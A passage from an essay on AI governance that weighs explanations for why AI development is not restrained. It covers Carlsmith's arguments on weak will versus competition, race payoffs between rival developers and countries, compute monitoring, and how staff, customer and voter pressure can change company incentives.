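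Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants a global pact between governments on the principle that humans must always control AI. His office says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The principle is minimal enough that racers, pacers and stoppers could all accept it, so governments could easily sign it and then break it without noticing. If the compact accomplishes anything, it will probably be through the independent checks.

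### When people wrongly diagnose weak will

The weak-will explanation tends to produce advice for a "we" that can't act on it. Carlsmith writes that when opponents of restraint admit that survival may depend on it, they are in effect saying that "our plan is to die" in the cases where it does. But nobody has that plan, since an executive plans to launch in the spring and a senator plans to avoid a difficult vote. Carlsmith avoids giving advice to an undefined "we" by distinguishing what companies, governments and groups of governments could each do. A reader can guard against the mistake by replacing "we" with the name of somebody who could carry out the advice by deciding to. If no name fits, the advice is a call to set up an institution, and whoever gives it should specify which one.

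Another error is to recommend restraint that only hands the lead to a rival. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first wins, 60% if the second wins, and 10% if neither rushes. If only the first country finds the willpower to hold back, the risk rises by ten percentage points, whereas joint restraint would lower it by at least forty. This argument against holding back alone is easy to abuse, because every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and they can't all be right. An outsider should compare the developers' safety records before anyone relies on it.

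Blaming humanity also spreads the blame so widely that nobody is held accountable. If eight billion people share the fault equally, the director who approved a dangerous launch bears no more of it than a farmer who has never used a chatbot. Courts and regulators can't work that way, because they need to know who signed the release and what the test results showed at the time.

The most dangerous error is to welcome a central authority as the will that civilization lacks. A world authority's power would serve the judgment of whoever ran it, whereas a person's willpower serves her own judgment. Concentrated power is one of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint. Within a country, he thinks, the body that orders a halt can stay separate from the companies that build AI, just as American aviation officials certify planes without making any. This is much harder between rival countries. If the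 United States had to show its safety case to an international body, it would assume that China would get its secrets. One way around this is for all the countries to share a single project, but that project would then hold all the power.

An authority trying to hold AI back for decades would have to monitor research as well as data centers. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such projects would itself be extremely scary.

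### When people wrongly diagnose competition

People who explain everything by competition make the opposite mistakes. The most common is fatalism, the belief that nothing will work because the race is a prisoner's dilemma and there is no world government. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, both describe little enthusiasm for regulation outside the industry or outside Anthropic. But expecting failure can help bring it about, and Carlsmith thinks people often dismiss restraint too quickly because they assume politics will stay as it is while AI transforms everything else. He believes a large coalition of countries that monitored computing power could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a world-ending system. Those first years would also be the most valuable for safety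 research.

Actors who could hold back can also use competition as an excuse. Anthropic says its delay let it move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It didn't need a treaty for this. Competition may explain why those people had been busy with other things, but the company could have looked for the problems sooner. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks puts the responsibility on the companies. That is fair for safeguards like these, but much less convincing for the pace of the whole industry.

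Governments can use the same excuse. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. That order makes sense for rules that would drive developers abroad, but less sense for a duty to report accidents, which Britain could impose now without giving anyone much of an advantage.

Finally, a table of payoffs for only Alder, Birch and Cedar makes it easy to forget that voters, employees and customers can change those payoffs.

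### Moral appeals as incentives

This gives people who like the language of weak will a good reply. Even if humanity isn't an agent and can't resolve to do anything, telling people that "we" are behaving recklessly may lead them to vote differently, turn down jobs or think less of a company that races, all of which hurt the company.

Amodei describes how this works in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He is not a neutral witness to his own company's influence, and he admits that a leading company has more power to improve the others' practices but also speeds up the whole field. Still, companies that compete so hard for engineers presumably care what engineers think. VandeHei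 and Allen report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Voters can do the same to politicians. Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centers won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November 2026. Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the new Congress, although it would need the president's signature.

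How much such pressure achieves depends on which game the companies are in. In the earlier assurance game, Alder needs to be 67% sure that Birch will pace. If angry staff and customers make racing worth 0.3 less to Alder, whatever Birch does, it needs to be only about 47% sure. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder still races unless the pressure makes racing worth over 1 less. So a fairly mild norm can be enough to slow companies that already want to slow down, while an opportunist will probably respond only to a law.

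Pressure can also make things worse. If the most worried engineers resign, the people who stay may be less careful, and nobody inside will be left to object. An appeal is more useful when it gives its listeners something specific to ask for. A recruit can't act on the message that humanity must grow up, but she can ask Alder whether outside assessors may publish their findings, and take another job if the answer is no.
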